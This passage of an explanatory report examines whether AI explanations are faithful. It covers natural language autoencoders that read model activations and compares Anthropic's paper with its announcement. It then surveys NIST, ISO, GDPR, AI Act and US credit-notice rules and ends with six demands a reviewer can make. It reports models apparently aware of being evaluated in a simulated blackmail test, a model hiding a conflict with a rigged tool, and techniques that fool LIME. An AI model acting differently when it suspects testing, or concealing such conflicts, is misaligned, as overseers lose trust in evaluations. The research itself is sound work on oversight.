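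Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. This doesn't answer the objection, because all the deleted claims were about the text the model was reading, not about what the state did. Even for claims about the text, the trend was too noisy to verify them individually.

#### A proof and an experiment

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader learns the truth. Suppose a verbaliser always wrote "mouse" where it should have written "rabbit", and "rabbit" where it should have written "mouse", and the reconstructor switched the words back before rebuilding the activation. Every reconstruction score would stay the same, but the descriptions would mislead anyone who read them. The same holds for any consistent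 relabelling.

The proof shows only what could happen, so Denamganaï also tested how much readers could learn from real descriptions. Automated readers had to rank a true account of a conversation above false or unrelated ones. A gain of 0% meant they did no better than with a description of some other conversation, and 100% meant a perfect ranking. When the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, readers based on the autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gained 58% to 74%. When the alternatives were copies of the true account with one or two claims altered, a language model reading the descriptions gained only 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for a second model, Gemma-3-12B. The same language model gained 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. The descriptions were good enough to identify the conversation but not to separate a true account of it from a similar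 false one.

#### Testing claims about causes

The altered claims in that experiment were about the contents of the conversation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used a prediction test for claims about causes, with behaviour they hadn't planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program and gave the wrong range for its random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so a good explanation of the mistake would point to the names.

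Karvonen and colleagues gave AI agents many transcripts, each with a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. Agents that could consult an autoencoder did no better than agents that saw only the transcript. The autoencoder's descriptions almost always mentioned both the feature being edited and the behaviour. But where the edit did change the behaviour, they linked the two as cause and effect in only 0.6% of cases.

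This is close to the gap that Šekrst and Geld describe, but the reconstruction score may not be its only cause. Karvonen and colleagues also tested activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations and are not scored on reconstruction. These didn't help either.

It is unclear whether activations contain the cause of a model's answer. Denamganaï repeated the hint test from earlier studies, looking for signs that a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A simple classifier trained on the activations could detect the hint's influence, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on another small model, Qwen3-8B, and found that neither longer training nor their improved autoencoder raised the score. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done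 under other conditions. Denamganaï's classifier is evidence against that for the two models it covered, because it found the information in their activations, though little of it reached the text.

The descriptions can still help an auditor find something to investigate, because they can reveal information that a model doesn't report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period when a book was written, and the native language of an essay's author. With almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself.

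### Do the researchers' precautions help?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat the reconstruction score as proof. They advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes rather than individual claims, and confirming any findings by other methods.

Reading for themes helps reviewers spot invented details, because claims that recur at several points in a text are more likely to be true. It helps less with claims about what role an internal state plays. If the descriptions at ten consecutive words all mention softening bad news, the same verbaliser still wrote all ten and may have made the same mistake each time.

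Confirming a description by another method does answer the objection, when such a method is available. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to questions written in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers followed this lead and confirmed it when they found faulty training examples, in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. In another case, they rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, and the descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. A trace like the one used for Dallas supported this.

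Šekrst and Geld argue that such confirmation is missing where people need it most. Researchers can know the right answer when they have planted a hidden aim in a model, but not when they audit a model before its release. In Anthropic's simulated blackmail test, for example, nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tried three changes that ought to raise or lower a model's belief that it is being tested. They compared test prompts with ordinary use, pushed the model's internal states towards or away from a pattern associated with being tested, and rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. One rewrite turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made the compound. References to testing in the descriptions generally rose and fell as expected, though some of the differences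 after rewriting were too small to distinguish from noise. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but object that it might represent artificial wording or benchmark format rather than a belief about being tested.

That objection is sound, but the weaker finding would still matter to a board deciding whether to release the model. If the model's internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, its good behaviour in tests may not carry over, whatever the state represents. Researchers could investigate this by suppressing the state and checking whether the model behaves worse, without first settling whether the state counts as a belief. But the board could not conclude that the model refrained from blackmail because it suspected a test, since none of the three checks tested what caused the model's behaviour.

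A lack of alarming descriptions is not reassuring either. In the blackmail test, the descriptions revealed suspicion less often than the model's own written reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this to sampling only 50 points in responses thousands of words long. Each description takes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) to write, so describing every point in a long transcript is impractical.

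### The paper and the announcement

Few non-technical reviewers will read the technical paper. They are more likely to read Anthropic's announcement from the same day, or press coverage based on it. The announcement describes the work in noticeably different terms from the paper.

| Subject | Technical paper | Public announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations" | "Natural Language Autoencoders: Turning Claude's thoughts into text" |
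| Activations | Vectors that encode a model's "internal state" | Numbers that "encode Claude's thoughts" |
| The blackmail test | Descriptions "suggest the model is aware it is being evaluated" | The description "reveals its suspicions" |
| False claims about the text | Made "at a substantial rate" | The method "sometimes" invents details |

The announcement cautions that explanations can be wrong and that errors about the model's reasoning are harder to detect than errors about the text, and it says Anthropic tries to confirm findings by other methods. It also states openly that an explanation counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, but a reader new to the subject could easily miss that this doesn't require the explanation to be true. The announcement describes invented details as "easy to catch by checking against the original text", which is right for a researcher with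 the transcript but not for an official who has only a two-page summary.

Šekrst and Geld say the paper is careful but the announcement is not. This contrast is a little too sharp, because the paper also makes strong claims. It concludes that the method can detect a model's unspoken awareness of being tested and interprets the reward experiment as evidence of the model's "latent belief". Šekrst and Geld point out that the model might respond to the edit as it would to a new instruction, whether or not the state was a belief.

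According to the announcement, descriptions read from Claude's internals indicate that it is aware of being evaluated on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. To produce such figures, the researchers took descriptions from 50 random points in each response and counted the response if even one referred to a test. The paper calls this rule arbitrary and recommends using the scores only to compare one set of responses with another. It also warns that a score of 20% does not mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time, which the announcement does not mention. The gap between the two figures is informative, but the 26% does not measure how often Claude knew it was being tested.

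## What do laws and technical standards already require?

A lender that refuses someone a loan has legal duties about what it tells them, whereas an AI company can describe its own research more or less as it likes. The laws and standards that apply use words such as "meaningful", "clear" and "accurate", but some require an explanation to be understandable, some require it to be faithful, and some require both.

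### NIST's four principles

The US standards agency NIST keeps these two requirements apart. In a report for the agency, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose four principles for AI systems that are meant to explain themselves:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its process.
- Meaningful: the people it is meant for can understand the explanation.
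- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- Knowledge limits: the system works only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output. A program that identifies birds should not name a species when someone gives it a photo of an apple.

Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that a system could satisfy their "explanation" and "meaningful" principles with an invented story, as long as people understood it. They include a principle of "explanation accuracy", their name for faithfulness, to rule this out. They distinguish it from "decision accuracy", which is whether the system's answer is right.

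Their survey describes several different ways to measure whether an explanation is meaningful. Some researchers ask people to predict the model's output, sometimes after a change to the input. Others compare people's speed and accuracy on a task with and without explanations, or ask people to rate the explanations. The prediction tests also give some evidence about faithfulness.

Phillips and colleagues write that researchers are still developing measures of explanation accuracy. Most of the measures they list are tests that change the input, or retrain or scramble the model. They also mention having people evaluate the explanations, which may measure only how plausible the explanations seem.

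Another method on Phillips and colleagues' list is to count how often a simpler model, offered as the explanation, gives the same outputs as the model it explains. They also cite a warning from Lakkaraju and Bastani that matching outputs isn't enough. A simple rule based on postcode might reproduce nearly every decision of a model that uses race, and it would badly mislead anyone who took it for the model's reasoning.

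The report sets no minimum score for either principle. Phillips and colleagues want the measures of accuracy to be flexible because different readers need different amounts of detail. They give the example of a neuroscience professor, who would explain a new finding differently to a colleague than to a student or a parent. This flexibility is reasonable, but it lets a supplier decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. The principles are also only proposals, so a supplier can ignore them without breaking the law.

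Phillips and colleagues compare AI explanations with human ones, which may help suppliers defend their systems. Doctors, judges and forensic scientists also have to give reasons for their decisions, and research suggests that people's explanations of their own judgments are largely unreliable. The report leaves open whether machines should meet a higher standard. One practical reason they should is that a lender can rerun a model with one fact changed and see how the result changes, which is impossible with a loan officer.

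### The international specification

ISO, the international standards body, published a technical specification on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254, in September 2025. ISO (2025) says it describes methods that can meet the objectives of various groups, including policy makers and end users, and gives guidance on which methods suit which objectives over a system's life. That scope includes no threshold, such as a minimum score for comprehensiveness.

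The draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254 that ISO (2025) circulated for comment has a clause on evaluating the "explainability component". It also has an annex on concerns and limitations, which covers confirmation bias, over-interpretation and "excessive persuasion", where an explanation is too convincing. Developers could find this useful. But if a supplier tells a hospital that it "follows ISO/IEC TS 6254", the hospital can conclude only that the supplier consulted a guide, not that its explanations passed a test. To find out what the guide recommends, the hospital would have to buy a copy for 204 Swiss francs.

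### A right to the procedure "actually applied"

European law goes further, because it gives individuals a right they can enforce. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press summary from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes the leading case. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided this information, and another asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do in practice.

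The Court answered in February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which personal data it used and how. The explanation must therefore be both faithful and understandable. A clear account of a procedure that the company didn't apply would fail. Handing over the algorithm would also fail. The algorithm is about as faithful as an explanation can be, but the Court held that it is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible one.

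The Court also suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Someone with access to the system can check such a statement by changing the data and rerunning the assessment.

An explanation could pass this check and still be incomplete. Phillips and colleagues point out that many very different changes may each reverse a decision, while an explanation often mentions only one. Suppose a company would have accepted a customer if she had either one fewer unpaid bill or a different address. The company could truthfully mention only the bill, and she would never learn that her address counted against her.

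Companies often object that the details are a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that does so must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't automatically deny access when a trade secret is at stake. An independent body therefore sees the protected material, but its task at that point is to decide on access. The Court's summary doesn't describe any test of whether the company's explanation matches the algorithm.

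### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives its current wording. The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of high-risk AI systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except systems in one category. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

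"Clear and meaningful" requires an explanation to be understandable. The article has no equivalent of "actually applied", though a court could well find that a false account of the system's role doesn't explain its role at all. The greater risk is that an organisation gives a true account that reveals very little. A bank might write that the system rated the applicant as high-risk and that a loan officer refused the application for that reason. This describes the system's role without naming any factor behind the rating. It is debatable whether it also covers the "main elements of the decision", and a manual written for Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs (2025) warns businesses that the article contains no detailed instructions on how to comply.

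Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so a customer like the one in the Austrian case would rely on the GDPR.

#### When does it apply?

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general date in the amended *Article 113*, which lists exceptions for other parts of the Act. But it may be of little use before 2 December 2027, because an amendment signed in July 2026 (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems until then. Those rules are in Chapter III, and the amendment didn't change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a law firm's guide to the changes, warns companies not to assume that every deadline has moved.

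However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III. For high-risk systems already in use before Chapter III's date of application, the amended Act applies to the organisations that provide or use them only if the systems' design later changes significantly. Read literally, this could let a bank keep using today's credit model, unchanged, without having to give anyone an Article 86 explanation even after December 2027. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. These provisions don't expressly settle whether someone can invoke Article 86 now, but a person refused credit in late 2026 would have a stronger claim under the GDPR.

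Technical standards won't provide the details soon either. Companies that follow the EU's official "harmonised" standards are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out by then. It covers how AI providers manage quality in their organisations.

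### American credit notices

American law most plainly requires explanations to be faithful. Since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, lenders that refuse credit have had to send the applicant a notice stating the "principal reasons". Under Regulation B and its official interpretation, which Shanklin and colleagues examine closely, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" by the lender. A lender that uses a scoring system can name only factors that the system scored, and it can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

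The requirement that explanations be understandable is weaker. A lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Stating "length of credit history" can be enough, even if the applicant has no idea what length would have been acceptable.

The interpretation also allows more than one way of choosing the principal reasons. For example, the lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score.

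These two methods can give different answers. Suppose an applicant gets 40 points for income and 20 for length of credit history. Applicants who only just passed average 50 and 25, so compared with them, the applicant falls furthest short on income. All applicants together average 45 and 35, so compared with that group, the biggest shortfall is in credit history. A lender giving only one reason could name either and still be following an official example. The accuracy requirement rules out invented factors but doesn't determine how to rank the real ones.

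#### What the notice is for

Shanklin and colleagues look for guidance in the purposes of the notice. One is to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. The other is to teach applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve their position or correct an error.

The two purposes can favour disclosing different reasons. For example, a model might refuse a woman credit mainly because of her marital status and partly because of a high card balance. The balance is more useful to her if she wants to apply again, because she can pay it down. But a notice that named only the balance would hide the discrimination that the law is meant to deter. The lender has to disclose the marital status because the rule forbids leaving out a principal reason.

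The purposes matter more when it is unclear which reasons are principal, as with the short credit history and high card utilisation that raised a score only in combination. Dividing the joint effect between the two factors makes sense if "principal" means most responsible for the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the regulation doesn't require that reading, since the notice never has to state how much each factor contributed. They conclude that a lender who divides the effect has to explain how the resulting notice serves the educational purpose.

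#### Recent changes

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator responsible for these rules, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 stating that lenders that use complex algorithms owe applicants accurate reasons, just as other lenders do. The CFPB withdrew both circulars in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the withdrawal did not affect the statute or the official interpretation, so the duty remains.

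A CFPB rule of April 2026 also left the notice duty in place, but it removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which concerned practices that harm a protected group even if the lender doesn't intend it. The regulation still prohibits treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, which is the kind of discrimination the notices mainly target. An applicant may learn from a notice that the lender relied on a factor that disadvantages one group, but now has less basis under Regulation B to challenge its use.

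| Instrument | Must the explanation be understandable? | Must it be faithful? | How should anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's four principles (voluntary) | Yes | Yes | Surveys tests, with no minimum score |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 (guidance) | Describes methods | Describes methods | No threshold in its scope |
| GDPR, after the Austrian case | Yes | Yes: "actually applied" | No set test, though the suggested comparisons are testable |
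| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes: "clear and meaningful" | Not expressly | No instructions |
| Regulation B | Only to a limited extent | Yes: "accurately describe" | Two examples of choosing reasons, but no test of the result |

### Explainers with an interest in the outcome

In all three legal regimes, the organisation that made the decision also writes the explanation. It may want to avoid complaints and lawsuits, and it usually has several explanations to choose from, because attribution methods disagree with one another and so do tests of faithfulness. Bordt, Finck and colleagues address this problem in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), where "adversarial" means that the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests. Shanklin and colleagues cite the paper to support the point that ambiguity lets providers choose explanations that are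 hard to contest.

A lender can avoid giving a controversial reason without lying. If one respectable method ranks length of credit history first and another ranks the applicant's district first, the lender can adopt the method that gives the less controversial reason. Every factor in the letter would be one the model had used, and the applicant could not tell from the letter that another method would have produced a different one.

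An interest in the outcome doesn't prove bad faith. Shanklin and colleagues examine a method of choosing reasons that researchers at Wells Fargo developed and the bank later applied to patent. But the researchers published the method, so outsiders could criticise its choice of comparison profile. A method that a lender kept private would be much harder to question.

Developers can also manipulate explanations deliberately. Phillips and colleagues describe a technique from Slack and colleagues that targets LIME, which explains a decision by querying the model about many slightly altered copies of the application. The developer wraps a biased model in a second program that recognises these copies. Real applications still get the biased decision, but the copies get answers that conceal the bias, and LIME builds its explanation from those answers. Hsia and colleagues used a similar detector to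 inflate the scores of explanations, whereas Slack and colleagues' technique corrupts the explanation itself.

In another technique, from Aïvodji and colleagues, the developer keeps the unfair model unchanged and builds simpler models that approximate it but are much fairer. The developer can then hide the unfairness by presenting the simpler models as the explanation.

Regulation B's accuracy requirement would forbid a notice based on either trick, and the GDPR's phrase "actually applied" seems to forbid it too. But the recipient couldn't detect the breach from the notice. Someone would have to compare the explanation with the model's decisions on real applications, and none of these laws routinely provides for that.

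### Developers with a policy to follow

Even developers with no reason to mislead anyone may fail to produce a good explanation. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, tested whether written policies help. Their participants were students on a graduate course in software engineering and machine learning, most of whom had work, internship or research experience in one of those fields. They designed explanations for an imaginary device that screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, by grading an image of the eye from 0 to 4. They had to explain both the product in general and an individual result.

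In the first experiment, 124 participants received a policy as guidance. Some got a single sentence from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which calls for plain-language documentation and for explanations that are "clear, timely, and accessible". Others got that sentence and a detailed list of requirements, such as stating the device's limitations and how to report harm. The researchers varied the stated purpose of the policy too. Participants had studied explanation tools in lectures and a lab session, and the task was designed to take about eight hours.

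The wording of the policy made little difference. People mostly wrote about what came naturally, such as the model's accuracy, and often ignored the rest of what the policy required. When they had to assess their own compliance, many claimed to have met requirements they plainly had not. A reviewer should keep that in mind when a supplier's evidence of compliance is its own statement.

In the second experiment, 70 participants received the detailed policy and knew that their grades depended on following it. Compliance rose on almost every requirement, but only 20% reported which personal data the device had used, and 47.1% gave a way to report misuse or harm. No explanation in either experiment fully complied.

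Enforcement improved understandability even less. Nahar and colleagues judged that 87.7% of the explanations for patients in the first experiment would require expertise in machine learning, compared with 85.7% in the second. Almost half of the individual explanations showed a picture of the eye with areas highlighted but no description of what the highlighting meant. One participant printed the importance scores for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Enforcement clearly reduced only one of the four kinds of failure the researchers tracked, which was neglecting how people would use the device. Participants who had to cover limitations and harms had to give at least a little thought to the device's use in a clinic.

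Only four of the individual explanations met the policy's target of an eighth-grade reading level, the level of a child of about 13. The result may slightly understate how readable the explanations were, because the standard formula counts long words against a text, and an explanation of diabetic retinopathy can hardly avoid them. The study was also limited because the researchers judged the explanations themselves instead of testing them on patients and nurses, and because the participants had no medical colleagues to consult, as a company's developers might. The two experiments took place in different semesters, and the second group was also told who their readers were, so grading wasn't the only difference between them.

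The study is mainly about understandability. Nahar and colleagues recorded obvious misuse of explanation tools, but they did not test whether correctly produced highlights showed what the model had relied on. Their policy required evidence that the model worked accurately and that the documentation served its purpose, so a participant could have met every requirement without checking that the explanation was faithful.

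One explanation that Nahar and colleagues considered suitable for patients names the disease, warns that it can lead to severe vision loss, and urges the patient to see an eye specialist promptly. Patients need this information, but it doesn't describe how the model graded the image. The researchers report that end users rarely want the technical details and would rather know that a model was involved, what data it used, and whether an independent party had audited it.

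## What can a reviewer without technical training insist on?

The law may require a lender's reasons to be accurate, but nobody routinely compares them with the lender's model. A reviewer who wants that comparison has to ask for it. In *Interpretability evaluation*, safety guidance from the University of York, Ward distinguishes whether an explanation satisfies the people it is for from whether it is faithful to the model. Reviewers can judge satisfaction themselves, but to judge faithfulness they need evidence from someone with access to the model. They can still specify what that evidence should be and notice when it is missing.

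A reviewer can make the six demands below without knowing any mathematics. Each draws on published work, but the list was compiled for this report. Nobody has tested it as a whole, so we don't know whether reviewers who use it would catch more unfaithful explanations.

### Six demands

#### 1. Name a specific cause

A reviewer can ask which factor led the model to this output and what value that factor had. A satisfactory answer names something in the record that someone could change and states how it affected the output.

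Many explanations make no claim about the cause of a result. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) gives the example of a car's "check engine" light. The light can be explained by saying that the car's program detected an irregular fuel flow, or that the driver should see a mechanic. The second explanation is more useful to most drivers, but it leaves out the cause. So does a letter that calls an applicant "high risk".

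*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes two messages that one person might receive about the same credit score. The first says that the person's low credit use is good and that lower is better. The second warns that having fewer than five accounts can look risky. The person can't tell whether to borrow more or less, because neither message states how much its factor moved the score.

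Šekrst and Geld propose that descriptions of a model's internal states have separate fields for what identifies the state and what it does. The same separation helps in explaining a loan refusal. The applicant can confirm that her card balances are high, since that is a fact about her, but she can't confirm that they caused the refusal, which is a claim about the model.

A specific claim can still be false, and its precision may make it more convincing. It may also leave out a second cause.

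#### 2. Say what would show the claim to be false

Šekrst and Geld's first condition for accepting an explanation of a model is that it was tested in a way that could have refuted it, because an explanation that no result could contradict would fit anything the model did. They also want the test to be independent, meaning that the system that writes the explanations can't have learned to satisfy it. The reconstruction score for natural language autoencoders isn't independent, because training adjusts the descriptions to raise it. An explanation gets credit in proportion to how many of its predictions come true when someone alters the model's state.

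One historical example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. A commission of experts watched him and was satisfied. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tried questioners who didn't know the answer, and Hans failed, because he had been reading cues in the questioner's posture. His earlier correct answers were no evidence that he could calculate, because he would have given them whether he was calculating or reading cues.

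A reviewer can ask, "What result would make you withdraw this explanation?" A good reply describes an observation that someone could make soon and that would be likely if the real cause were something else. Without that second condition, a supplier could choose a test that almost any explanation would pass. A supplier could also name a test without running it, so the next three demands are for results.

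#### 3. Predict new cases before running them

People can find reasons for a result once they have seen it. In an experiment that Šekrst and Geld recount, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers secretly swapped the pictures. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. The researchers could tell only because they had a record of the original choice. Predictions written down in advance provide a similar record for a model.

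A reviewer without technical training can insist that the supplier use the explanation to predict what the model will do in new cases. The reviewer, or a third party, picks cases that the model has not yet processed, and the supplier writes down what the explanation implies for each one before running the model. The supplier then reports how many predictions were correct and how many someone would have got right without the explanation. The second number is needed because, if a lender refuses 80% of applicants, predicting a refusal every time is right 80% of the time.

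Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, automated a version of this test. They added up the effects that a method assigned to each factor and used the total to predict the model's output on unseen cases. They adjusted only the overall level, so the predictions could draw only on the explanations. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the model's average output. On 13 real datasets, explanations based on Shapley values scored 0.798 and LIME scored 0.540. When the researchers shuffled the explanations, both scores fell below zero. Rescaling each factor's effect raised LIME's score to 0.762, so its low score was partly a problem of scale. These scores describe a method over many cases and can't show whether the explanation in one letter is accurate.

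An explanation can also predict well while naming the wrong cause, like the postcode rule that imitates a model based on race. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) thinks the news organisation ProPublica may have made the reverse mistake about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica imitated COMPAS with a simple formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. The formula could have matched the predictions even if COMPAS did not depend on race, because race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data.

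#### 4. Change the factor and run the model again

A reviewer can ask the supplier what happened to the output when it changed only the factor named in the explanation, and what happened when it changed factors the explanation did not name. This demand gives the most direct evidence about causes. Requiring that the unnamed factors have no effect would be too strict, since many models use dozens of factors a little. A satisfactory reply reports which unnamed factor had the largest effect and shows that it was smaller than the effect of the named one. Reviewers can also ask for tests of particular factors, such as gender or address.

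A reviewer can insist that the supplier test an explanation by changing the input in the real model. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes how LIME would explain a lender's refusal to an applicant called Steve. The lender uses LIME's simple formula to tell him how much more income he would have needed. But the formula is a straight-line approximation that soon becomes inaccurate away from Steve's current income, so the model might still refuse him at the higher income. Rerunning the model with that income would show whether it does.

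Changing one factor at a time can still miss a cause when either of two faults would be enough for a loan to be refused. A truthful answer about one change that would have secured the loan may also leave out another that would have worked.

#### 5. Show that the reason holds for other people

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) gives the example of a program that labels landscapes. If the program labels one picture a savannah because it contains a zebra, it should give every other picture with a zebra the same label. The paper defines "sufficiency" as the share of matching cases that get the same output, which is different from the deletion measure of that name. For a refused loan, a reviewer can ask how many other applicants fit the stated reason and how many of them the lender refused.

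*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) gives an example of a good reply. It explains one applicant's high-risk rating with a rule that combines a low score on an outside risk estimate and heavy use of available credit. All 700 past applicants who fit the rule also got a high-risk rating.

Other explanations fail this check. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) trained rule-based models on three credit datasets and collected the reasons that different methods gave for refusals. They then looked for people who fit one of those reasons but whom the model would not have refused. The false positive rate was 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33% on the three datasets for LIME's reasons, and zero for reasons taken from the model's own rules.

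The 19.78% is a share of the people the model did not refuse, so it doesn't mean that one in five LIME explanations was wrong. This is also a hard test for LIME, which is designed to describe a model only near a single case. The zero for the rule-based reasons was guaranteed, because every reason contained a complete rule from the model, and the model refuses anyone who fits a complete rule.

That guarantee allows reasons to be padded with irrelevant conditions. Suppose the model refuses everyone with an income below $5,000. Zhong and colleagues also count "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under" as a faithful reason, even though age played no part. They add such conditions deliberately, so that competitors can't reconstruct a lender's model from its explanations. Reasons with randomly chosen extra conditions also scored zero. Under the definition used in this reference, the padded reason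 is unfaithful because it names age as a cause. The fourth demand would expose this, because changing the applicant's age would not change the refusal.

A reason can be so detailed that it fits only one person. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that nobody can verify explanations by comparing the cases they fit if every case gets its own explanation. The reviewer should therefore ask for the number of people who fit, as well as the percentage. The count also has to come from the population in question. An animal recogniser's explanations might safely ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. Similarly, a lender that moves into a new market has to count again.

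Even if a rule fits every case counted, that shows only a pattern, not a cause. Chen and colleagues use rules like the one that fitted 700 applicants, and they write that these rules "do not explain the global model's computations".

#### 6. Say who ran the check and how often the method errs

A supplier can pick whichever explanation suits it, so a reviewer can insist that the supplier name a checker with no stake in the result, say which version of the model the checker tested, and give an error rate for explanations of the same kind.

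Šekrst and Geld point out that a new explanation method lacks the track record a human witness has. They would have the supplier report how often the method's checkable claims turn out false, and treat that rate as the minimum error rate for claims nobody can check. They also want stricter standards where a mistake would do more harm. A reported error rate may be enough for exploratory research. A claim about what an internal state does should pass an intervention test before it goes into a safety audit, and the supplier should label it a hypothesis until it passes.

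A reviewer can also insist on evidence that the check itself catches bad explanations. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations to test whether six quality measures could detect the damage. Infidelity failed to detect a shuffled explanation, and two measures that reward simplicity scored the damaged explanations higher than the intact ones. A reviewer can ask, "Has this check ever failed an explanation that you knew was bad?" without understanding how these measures work.

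An error rate is still an average, and it can hide much worse results for an unusual applicant.

### One refused loan

Suppose a bank's model rejects a woman's application. Her card balances are at 82% of her credit limits, and her oldest account is two years old. The replies in the table are invented.

| Demand | A good reply | An evasive reply |
|---|---|---|
| Name a cause | "Your balances were above 75% of your limits and your credit history was under three years. The model refused you because of the two together." | "Your overall profile did not meet our criteria." |
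| Say what would show it false | "If we set your balances to 50% and the model still refuses you, we are wrong." | "The model weighs hundreds of factors, so no single result could show that." |
| Predict new cases | "We predicted refusals for 20 new applicants who fit both conditions and gave your adviser the list first. The model refused all 20. It refuses 30% of applicants overall." | "The explanation fits the decisions we have already made." |
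| Change the factor | "With balances at 50%, the model approved you. With a four-year history, it also approved you. Changing your address or employer barely moved the score." | "Customers with lower balances usually get approved." |
| Show it holds for others | "In two years, 412 other applicants fit both conditions, and the model refused every one." | "We treat every applicant as an individual." |
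| Say who checked | "An outside auditor tested 500 of our letters on the current model. In 15 of them, changing the named factors made no difference." | "Our data team has full confidence in the system." |

Some of the evasive replies may be true. Customers with lower balances may well get approved more often, but they also differ from other customers in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show what the model would have done with this woman's application if her balances had been lower.

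The good replies support the claim that these two factors drove the refusal, but they don't show that the bank was right to refuse her. She could still argue that a short credit history is a poor reason to turn someone down.

She can ask the first two questions in a letter, but she probably couldn't get answers to the others herself, because they require access to the model or to other people's records. A regulator, an ombudsman or a consumer group could ask them once about the bank's whole method of writing letters. A hospital or a public agency is in a stronger position, because it can put the demands in the contract before it buys a system. If a reviewer can get only two of the six, the fourth and the sixth are probably the most valuable, because one tests the cause directly and the other gives some reason to believe the reported result.

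### The case for readable models

Rudin argues that for decisions with serious consequences, organisations should use models that people can read as they stand, such as a short list of rules or a table of points. Such a model serves as its own explanation, and that explanation is faithful because it is the computation. This avoids the problem of explaining a black box, which is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret.

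Part of the argument is that a separate explanation of a black box "must be wrong" somewhere. If it matched the model in every case, people could use it in place of the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the reviewer doesn't know which. This objection is strong against explanations that imitate a whole model, but weaker against a claim about one decision. "With balances at 50%, the model would have approved you" can be exactly true without describing how the model treats anyone else.

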